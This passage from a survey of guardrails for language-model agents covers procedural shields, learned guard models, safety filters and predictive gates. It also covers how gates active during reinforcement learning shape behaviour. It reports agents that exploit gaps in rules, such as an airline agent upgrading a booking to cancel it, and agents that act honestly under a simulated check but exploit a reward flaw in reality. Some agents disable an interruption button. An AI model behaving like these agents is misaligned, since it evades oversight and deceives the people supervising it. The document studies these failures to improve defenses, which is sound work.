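MENTOR is a *procedural shield*, a gate that keeps track of where the agent is in a procedure and what it still has to do. A language model first translates the manual into formal rules. Some concern order, such as "no booking until the agent has checked the distance", which temporal logic writes as

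$$\neg\,\text{book}\;\,\mathbf{W}\;\,\text{checked}$$

where $\mathbf{W}$ means that the left side must hold until the right side does. Others limit the arguments of a call, such as the travel class. Software then treats the task as a game in which the agent chooses calls and the environment chooses their results. At each point, it marks the calls after which no compliant ending can be guaranteed, and those that bring an unfinished duty closer to completion.

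When MENTOR blocks a call, it returns the relevant sentence of the manual and a call the agent could make instead, such as booking the same flight in economy. It also stops the agent from declaring the task finished while a duty is open, up to a preset number of calls. The agent can still choose any other permitted call, so it doesn't have to commit to a plan in advance. When the operator can change the model's token probabilities, a second version of the shield sets the probability of forbidden calls to zero and raises that of useful ones.

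The test measured the chance that an agent would complete the task and follow the manual in all five of five runs, so an agent that succeeds 90% of the time would score only 59%. On MANTRA, a benchmark from the same research group, the shield raised GPT-5.4 mini's score from 62% to 77% on office operations and from 34% to 61% on airline tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 23% to 26% in retail, which is within the margin of error. The weakest agents gained most. On a separate set of banking tasks, the small model Llama 3.1 8B went from 0% to 76%. Anand and colleagues also report better results on MANTRA than AgentSpec, DynaGuard and a third guard, Progent. Because the score combines completion with compliance, it doesn't show separately how often the shield stopped agents from finishing, but a shield that often did so could not have raised the score this much.

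MENTOR depends on a language model to turn free text, such as a tool's written answer, into labels that its rules can use. It also doesn't check what the agent writes to people, so in the shop it could supervise the refund but not the email. Its developers say it doesn't suit tasks that require a conversation.

### Guard models that learn to judge

A guard model learns from examples to make judgements that no simple rule can make, such as whether a paragraph in a complaint is manipulative. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model with 4 billion parameters that reads the task, the earlier steps and a proposed tool call, and classifies the call as safe or unsafe before it runs.

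The training examples come in groups. An automatic generator writes a trajectory that goes wrong at a chosen step. It then returns to that step and writes two safe continuations, one in which the agent refuses and one in which it notices the danger and finishes the task another way. The generator also writes a harmless task that uses the same tools, so that the guard doesn't learn to treat a tool as dangerous in itself.

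After learning to imitate 3,000 examples, the guard blocked too much. It classified 91.1% of unsafe cases correctly but only 69.3% of safe ones. The team then applied a variant of GRPO called Balance-GRPO. The guard earns half a point for the correct verdict and another half for also naming the correct type of risk. The algorithm calculates the usual advantage $A$ and multiplies it by two weights:

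$$A' = c\,\omega\,A$$

The weight $c$ is larger for whichever class, safe or unsafe, has fewer examples in the batch, and $\omega$ is larger for the class on which the guard is currently less accurate. Suppose 40 of 100 examples are safe. Then $c$ is 100/(2 × 40) = 1.25 for safe examples and about 0.83 for unsafe ones. Suppose also that the guard is right on 70% of safe examples and 90% of unsafe ones, and that the designers aim for equal accuracy and set the strength of the correction to 2. Then $\omega$ is 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4 for safe examples and 1 for unsafe ones. A safe example therefore has about twice the influence of an unsafe one with the same advantage.

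Accuracy after this training was 78.4% on safe cases and 86.4% on unsafe ones, compared with 75.3% and 88.3% after ordinary GRPO. An agent supervised by the balanced guard completed more harmless tasks on two benchmarks with planted instructions than one supervised by the ordinary GRPO guard. It completed 90.7% rather than 85.3% on AgentDojo, and 66.7% rather than 60.0% on AgentDyn. Attacks succeeded 0.3 percentage points more often under the balanced guard on both benchmarks.

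Compared with no guard, StepGuard cut the average success rate of attacks by 77.3%, from about 23% to about 5%, while task completion fell by only 2.8 points. The third benchmark, AgentHarm, measures whether agents carry out malicious requests from their own users. There, the score for malicious actions fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of harmless tasks also fell by about a quarter, from 70.9% to 52.8%. Zheng and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the guard.

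### When harmful actions are rare

Benchmarks contain many harmful actions, while a shop's daily traffic contains few. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and that a guard catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly stops 1% of harmless ones. It catches 9 and misses 1. It also stops about 100 of the 9,990 harmless actions, so the share of alarms that are real is

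$$\frac{9}{9+99.9}\approx 8\%$$

This guard is correct about 99.0% of the time. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here, because a guard that never raised an alarm would be correct 99.9% of the time and catch nothing.

At StepGuard's accuracy on the test cases, the same traffic would produce between 8 and 9 catches and more than 2,100 false alarms. This forecast is too pessimistic, because the test sets contain many cases that are hard to tell apart, and a guard that stopped a fifth of ordinary actions would probably have caused far more task failures on AgentDojo. An operator needs the false-alarm rate on its own traffic, which no benchmark can provide.

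How much a false alarm matters depends on what happens next. If the agent receives an explanation and finds another way, the false alarm may delay it by a few seconds. If every alarm goes to a clerk, the clerk has to read about 109 cases to find 9 real ones. A symbolic rule applied to correct data doesn't misjudge whether its condition is met, but the condition may still exclude a refund that the shop would have wanted to pay.

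### Steering back to safety

Most guards respond to danger by refusing. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) points out that refusal can itself cause harm. If an AI system is driving a car towards an obstacle and a guard blocks its next command, the car hits the obstacle. The paper borrows the *safety filter* from control theory, the mathematics of keeping machines such as aircraft within safe limits. The filter replaces a dangerous action with a safe one.

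The designers first define a margin $\ell(s)$, the distance between the current state of the world and failure. For a shopping assistant, it could be the customer's bank balance minus the money they need to live on that month. The value of a situation is then the smallest margin that will ever occur if the agent does its best to stay safe from now on:

$$V=\max_{\pi}\;\min_{t\ge 0}\;\ell(s_t)$$

Suppose the customer has 1,000 dollars and must keep at least 800. A purchase of 150 leaves a margin of 50, so a check on the purchase alone would allow it. But if an unavoidable bill of 100 arrives on Friday, the margin will fall to −50. The purchase therefore has a negative value, and the filter replaces it with an action from a second policy that only maximizes the margin.

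Both parts of the guard, the value estimate and the fallback policy, are trained by reinforcement learning on the outcomes of simulated attempts. The agent's own weights don't change, and the same guard can supervise different agents. Pandya and colleagues tested the guard in simulations of driving, online shopping and advice to a human driver. They report that it recognised danger more accurately than guards trained on text labels or on the immediate result of an action, and that it balanced safety and task performance better than guards that only block.

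The formula describes a perfect guard, but training only approximates it, and the result can be wrong in unfamiliar situations. The method also needs a failure that designers can measure and a fallback that is safer. A car has both, with braking as the fallback. For a disputed refund, the safest fallback is usually to wait, and a refusal already does that.

### Why prediction does not always help

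A simpler way to look ahead is to ask a language model to predict what a proposed action will lead to. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that received no predictions, agents that could use predictions as advice, and agents whose actions had to pass a gate based on the predictions. By default, the same model acted and predicted. The table compares the agents without predictions to the gated agents on office-style digital tasks and simulated household tasks.

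| Agent's model | Safety score, digital | Task completion score, digital | Confirmed safe successes, household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

On the digital tasks, the gate improved the safety scores of all four models, but it lowered completion for three of them and used 6.3 times as many tokens as running without predictions. On the household tasks, only Gemini clearly gained. Advice without a gate was less worthwhile, with safety scores falling to 73.4 for Qwen and 62.5 for GLM. Agents that consulted a prediction on the digital tasks changed their action in about nine out of ten cases, but the measured rate of safety improvement never exceeded 20%.

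Unreliable predictions partly explain this. Because most actions are harmless, a predictor can have high accuracy and still miss many of the dangerous ones, as in the base-rate example. The predictions were also worse for more distant consequences, which are the main reason for having a predictive guard. Changing the predictor didn't remove the trade-off. With Qwen as the agent and a different model making the predictions, the gate again improved safety, but the agent completed fewer tasks.

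Agents also made poor use of the predictions they received. When Zhao and colleagues deliberately corrupted the predictions, some of the safety gains remained, so the benefit may have come partly from making the agent reconsider, regardless of the prediction's content. Even when the team supplied predictions it had verified in a sandbox, agents broke rules later in the same task, because a correct prediction about one action doesn't prevent violations in later ones.

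These results don't refute the control-theoretic guard, which learns from measured outcomes and supplies a replacement action. But nobody has yet shown that it works outside simulations where failure is clearly defined.

### Do more layers make an agent safer?

The usual argument for several guardrails is that one catches what another misses. If three checks each miss 10% of harmful actions and their failures are independent, together they miss 0.1%. But if 5% of harmful actions are of a kind that none of the checks can detect, and the checks fail independently on the rest, together they miss just over 5%, about fifty times as many, even though each still misses 10% overall.

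The experiments above don't settle which of these is closer to the truth, because they test guards singly or as a bundle with shared rules. There are reasons to expect shared failures. Soteria's verifier and monitor use the same formulas, so a wrongly written rule causes errors in both. In its tests, the NeMo judge used the same language model as the agent it was judging, and a text that causes one to err may well do the same to the other. A rule about the refund limit and a model that checks for manipulation have less in common, so they are a more promising pair than two language-model judges.

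False alarms accumulate even when the checks are independent. Three checks that each stop 1% of harmless actions together stop about 3%, or nearly 300 of the 9,990 in the earlier example.

Layers also help only if at least one of them has the relevant information. Progent's rules check the arguments of each call but not the results of earlier calls, so they couldn't make a software installation depend on the outcome of a security scan. In the shop, a refund may pass every check if the order record lacks an earlier refund made by telephone. Entering telephone refunds promptly would help, but another check on the same database wouldn't.

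Finally, someone has to write rules for the risks that matter. Of the 80 safety and security benchmarks for agents that Hong and colleagues reviewed, 61% gave the agent no safety rules and another 24% gave only general goals, such as refusing anything unsafe. Formal methods still depend on correct and complete rules. MENTOR's translation of the manual can match every test case and still be wrong, and He and colleagues had to correct some of Soteria's rules and add missing ones while auditing their results.

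Even correct rules can have loopholes. In one of the airline tasks, an unguarded agent had to cancel two bookings. It upgraded one to business class, which made the booking eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled both. The benchmark gave it full marks. Soteria's monitor would have stopped the cancellations because the agent hadn't checked whether any flight had already flown. But the monitor's cancellation rule accepts any booking that an earlier lookup showed to be in business class. An agent that upgraded the booking, looked it up again and made the missing check would apparently satisfy that rule and still cancel a ticket the airline meant to keep.

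## What an agent learns when a guardrail is part of its training

The guardrails in the previous section supervised agents trained without them. If a guardrail is active during training, blocking an action can change the reward and therefore the agent's weights. The agent might then learn to follow the guardrail's rule, to exploit cases that the rule misses, or to act as if the guardrail did not exist.

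Which of these happens depends partly on whether the learning algorithm links a reward to the action the agent proposed or to the action the system executed.

### Proposed and executed actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the standard model of reinforcement learning to study this. In the standard model, the policy $\pi$ picks an action in state $s$ and the environment carries it out. Langlois and Everitt add a function between the two:

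$$P_A(a\mid\pi,s)$$

$P_A(a \mid s, \pi)$ is the probability that the system executes action $a$ in state $s$ when the agent has policy $\pi$. A Markov decision process with this function added is called a *modified-action Markov decision process*. If nothing interferes with the agent's actions, $P_A$ equals $\pi$. A gate on refunds moves probability from "pay the refund" to "do nothing". $P_A$ can depend on the whole policy as well as the current proposal, so it also covers a supervisor who tests the agent in a simulation before letting it act.

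Learning algorithms optimise different mathematical objectives, which all lead to an optimal policy for the same environment when there is no gate. Adding a gate can make the algorithms learn different behaviour.

*Reward maximisation* looks for the policy that collects the most reward in the world as it is, including the gate:

$$\pi^{\text{RM}}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R_t\;\Big|\;\pi\Big]$$

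Evolution strategies, which try many variants of a policy and move towards those that score well, work this way. They adapt to the gate because a policy that repeatedly triggers it scores lower.

*Bellman optimality* is the objective behind Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for executing action $a$ in state $s$:

$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big]$$

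The value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$. $P_A$ does not appear in this equation, so the value is computed as if the agent could always execute the best next action, even one the gate would block. Langlois and Everitt prove that the solution is the best policy for a world without the gate, even though the agent learned with the gate in place.

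Another algorithm, Sarsa, replaces the maximum with the value of the action that comes next. With a gate present, designers have to choose between the next action that the policy proposes and the one that the system executes. Using the proposed action gives the same policy as Q-learning. Using the executed action gives

$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim P_A(\cdot\mid\pi,s')}\big[Q(s',a')\big]$$

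An agent trained in this way chooses its current action as though the gate will let it through, but it accounts for the gate in later steps. It therefore avoids situations in which it expects the gate to interfere.

### The same refund under each objective

Suppose the shop's agent can settle a complaint in three ways. A direct refund earns a reward of 10 if it goes through, but the gate blocks it 90% of the time, and a blocked refund earns 0. A refund through the approval form takes longer and earns 6. A "goodwill credit" earns 8, and the gate's rule omits it by mistake.

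The direct refund earns an average reward of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, compared with 6 and 8 for the other two options. An agent that maximises reward therefore issues the goodwill credit, which earns 8.

Q-learning instead records each reward under the action that was executed. When a direct refund goes through, it records 10 under "direct refund", and when the gate blocks one, it records 0 under "do nothing". The value of a direct refund therefore stays at 10, and the agent keeps proposing it even though its average reward is 1.

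The version of Sarsa that uses executed actions differs from Q-learning only if there is an earlier step. Suppose the agent first chooses between keeping the complaint and passing it to a colleague for a reward of 5, with no discounting. If the Sarsa agent kept the complaint, it would propose the direct refund, as the Q-learning agent would. But it values keeping the complaint at 1, the average reward from the executed actions, so it passes the complaint on. The Q-learning agent expects 10 from keeping the complaint, so it keeps it. The reward maximiser also keeps it and collects 8.

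None of these agents uses the approval form. If the shop extends its rule to goodwill credits and blocks 90% of them, the average reward for a credit falls to 0.8 and the reward maximiser switches to the form, but the Q-learning agent still proposes the direct refund. Adapting to a gate is therefore useful unless the rule has a gap that the agent can find, in which case it is harmful.

The agent that uses the gap would have the best-looking log, because the gate would never block it. The Q-learning agent would fill the log with blocked refunds, and from those the shop could tell that something is wrong with the reward.

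### Conditions for convergence

The proofs describe what the algorithms learn eventually, under conditions that a real agent may not meet. Langlois and Everitt assume a finite number of states and actions, bounded rewards, and a table with a separate value for each state-action pair. The learning rate must shrink slowly enough for the agent to keep learning and fast enough for random variation to average out. A rate of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on for successive visits to a pair satisfies both requirements.

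The system must also execute every action in every state infinitely often. The 90% gate allows this, because one direct refund in ten goes through. A gate that blocked every direct refund would violate this condition. The algorithm would never update the value of a direct refund, so the agent's behaviour would depend on that value's initial setting in the table, and we could no longer use the theorem to predict it. Random exploration wouldn't help, because the gate would block those attempts too.

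Both versions of Sarsa also need the policy to settle on the highest-valued action over time. The version that uses executed actions needs its equations to have a solution as well. Langlois and Everitt construct a case with no solution, in which the system replaces an action only when the policy chooses it with certainty.

### Honest in simulation, dishonest in reality

Langlois and Everitt also tested the theory in a small environment where an agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality. In simulation, honest work earns 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1. In reality, honest work earns 2 and exploiting the flaw earns 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a reward of −3.

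The team trained agents with each algorithm 100 times. Each algorithm gave the same result every time, and none produced an agent that did honest work in reality. Agents trained with Q-learning, or with Sarsa using proposed actions, chose reality, tried to exploit the flaw and got caught. Agents trained with Sarsa using executed actions chose the simulation and exploited the flaw there. Agents trained with evolution strategies worked honestly in simulation and exploited the flaw in reality, which earned them the maximum reward of 3.

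Langlois and Everitt write that the agents that kept getting caught are arguably the most preferable, despite their low rewards, because they make the faulty reward obvious. This is an advantage only if someone responds to the problem. If a shop left such an agent in service, the gate would block most refunds and customers wouldn't get their money.

### Agents that accept interruption

The theory builds on 2016 work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, who studied people interrupting an agent and temporarily replacing its policy. The goal is *safe interruptibility*, which *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) defines as an agent neither seeking nor avoiding interruptions.

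Their test environment shows why ordinary training works against this. An agent crosses a grid to reach a goal worth 50 points and loses a point for every step. On the way it must pass through a cell that has a 50% chance of stopping it for the rest of the episode, which lasts up to 100 steps. It can first make a detour to press a button that disables the interruption. If the direct path took 10 steps and the detour 16, the direct path would earn an average of 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × (−100) = −30 and the detour would earn 34, so an agent that maximises reward would press the button.

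Orseau and Armstrong showed that Q-learning ignores interruptions if the system treats them as replacements for the agent's action, but ordinary Sarsa does not. Leike and colleagues attributed the difference to the standard distinction between *off-policy* algorithms such as Q-learning, which can learn from actions that another policy chose, and *on-policy* algorithms such as Sarsa, which learn from their own. Langlois and Everitt found that this distinction does not predict the outcome, because Sarsa with proposed actions is on-policy and still ignores interruptions.

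An agent can also go wrong by ignoring interference with its actions. In another test environment, a bottle of whisky gives a small reward but makes the agent's later actions partly random. The algorithms that left the off switch alone drank the whisky, and those that avoided the whisky disabled the switch. Neither group could distinguish legitimate supervision from self-inflicted damage, because supervision and damage both replace the agent's chosen action.

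Designers can control which interference the agent adapts to by choosing how they record actions. If they record the action the agent proposed, the agent treats the interference as part of how the world responds, and even Q-learning adapts to it. They could record a supervisor's intervention as a replaced action, and damage as a consequence of the agent's choices. This requires the replacement to depend only on what the policy does in the current state.

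### Which objective GRPO resembles

Neither of these papers analyses GRPO, so what follows is an inference from how the method works.

GRPO adjusts the probabilities of the tokens the model produced, which are its proposals, but it scores the trajectory that followed, including any blocks. It therefore treats the gate as part of the environment and should behave like a reward maximiser. Leike and colleagues support this reading by listing policy gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, among those that are not safely interruptible without modification.

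In the refund example, suppose a group of four attempts contains two blocked refunds that score 0, one use of the approval form that scores 6 and one goodwill credit that scores 8. The advantages are about −0.98 for each blocked refund, +0.70 for the approval form and +1.26 for the credit, so the update discourages direct refunds and encourages both alternatives. Once direct refunds have become rare, a typical group might contain two uses of the form and two credits, scoring 6, 6, 8 and 8. The form now has an advantage of −1 and the credit +1, so training moves the agent away from the approved route and towards the credit, which the rule doesn't cover.

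This happens only if the agent tries the goodwill credit during training, because GRPO can only choose among behaviours it has sampled, whereas a reward maximiser would in theory find the best policy. If every attempt is either a direct refund or the approval form, the agent learns to use the form, as the shop wanted. The clipping rule and any penalty for moving far from the original model also slow large changes.

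How much a block lowers the agent's score also matters. In the kettle example, the blocked agent could recover and still score 1, but here a blocked refund ends the attempt with a score of 0.

GRPO may also differ from evolution strategies when a supervisor tests the policy in a simulation before letting it act. Evolution strategies compare complete policies, so they can favour one whose honest behaviour in the simulation leads to a reward in reality. GRPO credits only the tokens in the trajectories it scores. If those trajectories don't include the supervisor's simulation, the update cannot directly reward good behaviour there. None of these sources tests whether this makes GRPO safer in practice, and a model that generalises might still learn the connection.

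### Removing a filter that was present in training

Robotics experiments from 2022 and 2024 directly measured what can happen when developers train an agent with a filter and then remove it. The experiments used small controllers instead of language models.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, trained simulated drones to fly a figure of eight. Their filter simulates a short stretch of flight, and if the proposed command would lead to a violation of the limits on position, speed or angle, it substitutes the nearest safe command. The training algorithm was PPO, the predecessor of GRPO. In some runs, they left the filter on in training and subtracted a penalty from the reward:

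$$r' = r-\alpha\,\lVert u_{\text{proposed}}-u_{\text{executed}}\rVert^2$$

The penalty grows with the size of the correction, and the designers set its weight $\alpha$. These runs also started every flight from a state from which the filter could keep it safe. A flight could score at most 250.

| Training | Average score with the filter | Average score without it |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
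| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The first row represents a safeguard that developers add after training. It lowered the score by about 10% because the drone kept attempting actions that the filter blocked. Training with the filter removed this loss, and a penalty weight of 1 gave the best score of all with the filter on. When the team switched the filter off, the drone trained with that weight could hardly follow the path.

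The shop would probably see the same effect if its gate silently cut a $400 refund to $40. The attempt would score 1, and the update would make the tokens for "400" more likely. PPO likewise stored the drone's proposed command with the result of the filter's correction. If the penalty was small, a bad command that the filter corrected could still earn a good reward.

A heavier penalty mostly solved this problem for the score, but not for safety. With a penalty weight of 10, the average score was the same with and without the filter, though individual flights varied much more without it. All the drones broke the limits at least some of the time once the filter was off. During training with the filter, only 0.22% of steps broke them, compared with 82.8% for drones trained with neither the filter nor the penalty.

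A small race car did better in an earlier study, *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap* (Evans, Betz and colleagues, 2022). It trained on a real track with a supervisor that took over the steering whenever the agent's choice would lead to a crash. Each intervention ended the training episode with a penalty of −1, and the agent received no other reward. After two laps, or about ten minutes, the team removed the supervisor. The car then completed laps by itself in 32.5 seconds, compared with 35.5 for an agent trained in simulation. In simulated tests on one difficult track, agents trained with the supervisor finished 95% of laps without it, and conventionally trained agents finished 70%.

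Because each intervention ended the episode, the agent could never earn credit for what happened after a correction. The task also suited the method because the car moved at a constant speed and could avoid interventions only by steering well. By contrast, a shop agent rewarded only for not being blocked could get a perfect score by doing nothing.

Developers can't tell from results with the gate on whether the agent has learned the rule or come to rely on the gate. If they want to remove the gate later, they need to test the agent without it in a sandbox.

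### The same verifier as gate and reward

With language models, developers can reuse a gate's judgements as process rewards. *SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this for an agent that operates a simulated electricity network. Some lines start out overloaded, and the agent has to make several changes to bring them back within their limits.

An ordinary gate handles this poorly. A gate that allows only actions that leave the network fully safe blocks every first step of a repair. One that allows any action that lowers the total overload can approve a change that takes two lines from overloads of 10 and 10 to 19 and 0.1. The total falls from 20 to 19.1, but one line gets much closer to failure.

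SiLR's verifier tries each proposed change on a copy of the simulator. It allows the change if no new line becomes overloaded and no overloaded line gets worse, with a small tolerance. Zhou and colleagues prove that a gate cannot reproduce this rule by reducing the state to one number and comparing it with a threshold. A single number ranks any two states, even when each is worse than the other in some respect, so the gate must allow a harmful move between them in at least one direction. The verifier's tolerance can also permit harm, because an overload may grow by 5% per step, which could add up to about 48% over eight steps.

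In three selected scenarios, an agent with the SiLR gate removed all overloads in 21 of 21 attempts. It succeeded in 9 of 21 with the best gate based on total overload, 1 with no gate, and none with the gate that demanded full safety at once. Across all 24 scenarios in the benchmark, the agent scored 120 of 120 with SiLR and 96 of 120 with the total-overload gate. SiLR's advantage over the total-overload gate therefore shrinks from 57 percentage points in the selected scenarios to 20 on the full benchmark, which is the better guide to its size.

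A gate that only checked for newly overloaded lines came close on task success, with 113 of 120. But in a separate test with two types of violation, it would have allowed 63.2% of 42,410 unsafe actions, while SiLR allowed none.

Zhou and colleagues turned the comparison of states into a score for training. With one type of violation, an allowed step earns up to 0.6 for removing overloads and up to 0.3 for reducing the remaining ones, and loses up to 0.3 if a line gets worse. Suppose two lines are overloaded by 10 each. Removing one overload earns 0.6 × 10/20 = 0.30. Also halving the other adds 0.3 × 5/20 = 0.075, for a total of 0.375. A reward that only counts overloaded lines gives 0.5 in both cases, so the agent can't learn from it that also halving the second overload is better.

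A bare "allowed" or "blocked" verdict is a worse reward because it was designed to keep out bad actions, and an action can be allowed without being useful. If every allowed step earns half a point, an agent can collect 4 points by making eight harmless changes that achieve nothing. By the team's calculation, repairing the network in three steps earns only 1.5.

The team then trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, with GRPO on nine hard scenarios. The team kept the gate on during training for all three rewards, then tested the trained models with and without the gate.

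| Reward used in training | Recovery with the gate | Recovery without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| Detailed score | 95.6% | 84.4% |
| Verdict only | 88.9% | 73.3% |
| Number of overloaded lines | 88.9% | 66.7% |

All three rewards improved the agent as long as the gate remained. Without it, the agent trained on the detailed score still did better than the untrained model, but the other two did worse, much like the drones with a light penalty.

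However, there is only weak evidence that the agent retains what it learned once the gate is removed. The 84.4% rate represents 38 of 45 attempts over five training runs, and the untrained rate is equivalent to 35 of 45. The 95% confidence interval, 71% to 92%, includes the untrained rate. The intervals for the other two rewards also include it, so it isn't certain that those rewards made the agent worse. On 15 scenarios not used in training, the agent trained with the detailed score recovered 14 times without the gate, compared with 9 for the untrained model. Zhou and colleagues report a *p*-value of 0.04 for this difference, using a one-sided test that considers only an improvement. A two-sided test gives about 0.08.

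SiLR also depends on an accurate simulator. Software can solve the equations for an electricity network before each action, but a shop can't simulate how a customer will react to a refused refund.

### Safety verdicts in the reward for language agents

A reward for safe reasoning in an agent has to cover how the model uses its tools as well as what it writes. In *SafeEvolve*, Mao, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested such a reward on two models with 4 billion parameters each.

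Their verifier gives every trajectory a utility score $U$ for completing the task and a safety score $S$ for avoiding the specified harm. Ordinary tasks earn $U$ and malicious requests earn $S$. When the task is harmless but a tool result contains a planted instruction, the reward combines both:

$$R=\lambda_U U+\lambda_S S+\lambda_{US}\,U S$$

The agent receives the last term only if it both completes the task and resists the attack. With invented weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, an agent that stops as soon as it sees the planted instruction receives 0.3, and one that ignores the instruction and finishes the task receives 1.

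Adding safety to the reward was not enough by itself. After ordinary GRPO training with this reward, Qwen3.5-4B completed 30.93% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks, down from 59.79%. It also complied more with malicious requests on AgentHarm, where its harmful score rose from 56.45 to 63.82. The other model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, had a larger increase, from 34.96 to 57.11.

Mao and colleagues attribute this to unstable supervision from the verifier's rewards alone. GRPO's reliance on contrast within a group of attempts may also have contributed. The second model refused only 7.39% of AgentHarm's malicious requests before training. If it refused each training request at the same rate, more than half of its groups of eight attempts would contain no refusal to reinforce. This calculation is only illustrative, since the training tasks differed from the benchmark and refusal rates vary between requests.

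### Changing the harness and the policy in turn

SafeEvolve instead improves both the harness and the policy. The harness supplies a safety prompt and a collection of *skills*, short written procedures that the system retrieves for a given task. One skill is to treat text from outside sources as evidence and keep following the user's original request.

A stronger language model examines past trajectories and proposes a change to one part of the harness. The system runs the same tasks with the old and new versions. It keeps the change if the average reward rises by a set margin and if safety, performance on ordinary tasks and the quality of execution don't get worse. In one run, this process expanded the skill collection from 26 to 47.

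The policy then learns to use the skills, first by imitating successful trajectories and later by training with GRPO while the skills are in its prompt. The paper states a single objective for the policy and harness together, but the method updates them separately so that each change has an identifiable source.

| Model and method | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | AgentHarm harmful score | AgentHarm harmless-task score |
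|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.5-4B**, unchanged | 59.79% | 2.37% | 56.45 | 83.09 |
| GRPO alone | 30.93% | 1.77% | 63.82 | 85.30 |
| New skills, same weights | 64.95% | 0.92% | 16.80 | 77.46 |
| SafeEvolve | 61.86% | 0.79% | 12.27 | 71.31 |
| **Qwen3-4B**, unchanged | 44.33% | 13.38% | 34.96 | 43.57 |
| GRPO alone | 41.24% | 9.77% | 57.11 | 63.16 |
| New skills, same weights | 49.48% | 2.03% | 15.17 | 50.54 |
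| SafeEvolve | 60.82% | 2.42% | 15.47 | 63.43 |

The written skills account for about 90% of the fall in Qwen3.5-4B's harmful score, without any change to the model's weights. Training the policy as well lowered the score by another 4.5 points. But it also lowered performance by 3 percentage points on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks and 6 points on AgentHarm's harmless ones, so an operator could reasonably prefer to use the skills alone.

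Training improved the other model in different ways. Its harmful score and resistance to planted instructions hardly changed from the skills-only version, but it completed many more harmless tasks and refused 71.93% of malicious requests outright, compared with 22.85% with the skills alone. This fits the team's argument that a weak model may need to practise with a sophisticated harness before it can follow it.

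Mao and colleagues say that this training turns the harness's guidance into the policy's own behaviour. The drone and SiLR experiments suggest testing this directly by removing the skills and measuring the trained model again. The main comparisons don't include that test, so they can't separate what the policy has learned from what it reads in its prompt each time.

SafeEvolve stores every edit to the harness with the information needed to undo it. But once the policy has trained with a skill, deleting the skill's text does not restore the earlier weights. The operator would also need to restore the earlier version of the model, or the policy would be running under a harness it had never trained with.

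Skills may also work poorly with a model that did not train with them. When the team gave Qwen3.5-4B's skills to other models, one with 1.7 billion parameters gained little, and one with 8 billion became safer but sometimes completed fewer tasks under attack. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) likewise notes that a harness strict enough for one model blocks another too often. Its method searches for rules and code that suit a particular model and application, without changing the model's weights. With the resulting harness, no attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, and the agent completed 82.8% of tasks. A separate review step rejects rules that depend on quirks of the benchmark, because an automated search can exploit a flawed test just as a policy can.

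How best to combine the two kinds of change is still an open question, even for ordinary performance. *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026) reports that, in cases where imitation had failed, weaker models improved when an expert corrected specific points in the models' own attempts. The corrections did not change how the models usually planned.

### Adapting the safeguards and leaving the policy alone

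*SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weights of the model that carries out the tasks fixed, while the harness and a guard model adapt during use. Tasks arrive one at a time, and the system can use what it learns from a task only on later ones.

The harness changes after every task, and can revise its safety prompt, stored experience, skills, permissions and rules for acting on the guard's verdicts. The guard changes less often. Its training rewards correct verdicts and penalises mistakes, with a heavier penalty for missed dangers than for false alarms. Only the guard receives this reward, so the agent's weights can't adapt to pass the guard.

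The test used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on a stream of 1,024 tasks from two safety benchmarks. Unsafe outcomes occurred in 74.71% of tasks when the model ran alone and in 28.42% with SafeCoEvo's starting harness and guard. Letting the harness adapt reduced this to 17.97%, and also training the guard after the first 512 tasks reduced it to 14.01%. The share of tasks completed rose from 43.75% with the fixed safeguards to 76.08% when both the harness and the guard adapted.

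The closest competitor was *SHE* (2026), which revises a safety prompt, a list of rules, a memory of unresolved failures and a policy on tool use, but does not train a guard. After Cheng and colleagues adapted it to the same stream, it had unsafe outcomes in 24.06% of tasks and completed 63.93%. SafeCoEvo beat it before the guard training, so the difference comes mainly from how the two harnesses learn.

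The conditions favoured learning from experience. About 60% of the tasks in the stream came from only six scenarios in one benchmark, so later tasks often resembled earlier ones. After every task, the benchmarks also supplied official feedback on whether the outcome was safe. A shop often gets such feedback late. Until it arrives, a harness that updates itself after each case would be learning from cases that only appeared to have gone well.

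The harness and guard also learn from the same feedback, so a systematic mistake in that feedback can affect both. If the feedback repeatedly marks goodwill credits as safe, the harness may write a skill that recommends them while the guard learns to let them through.

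## Where people review and approve an agent's work

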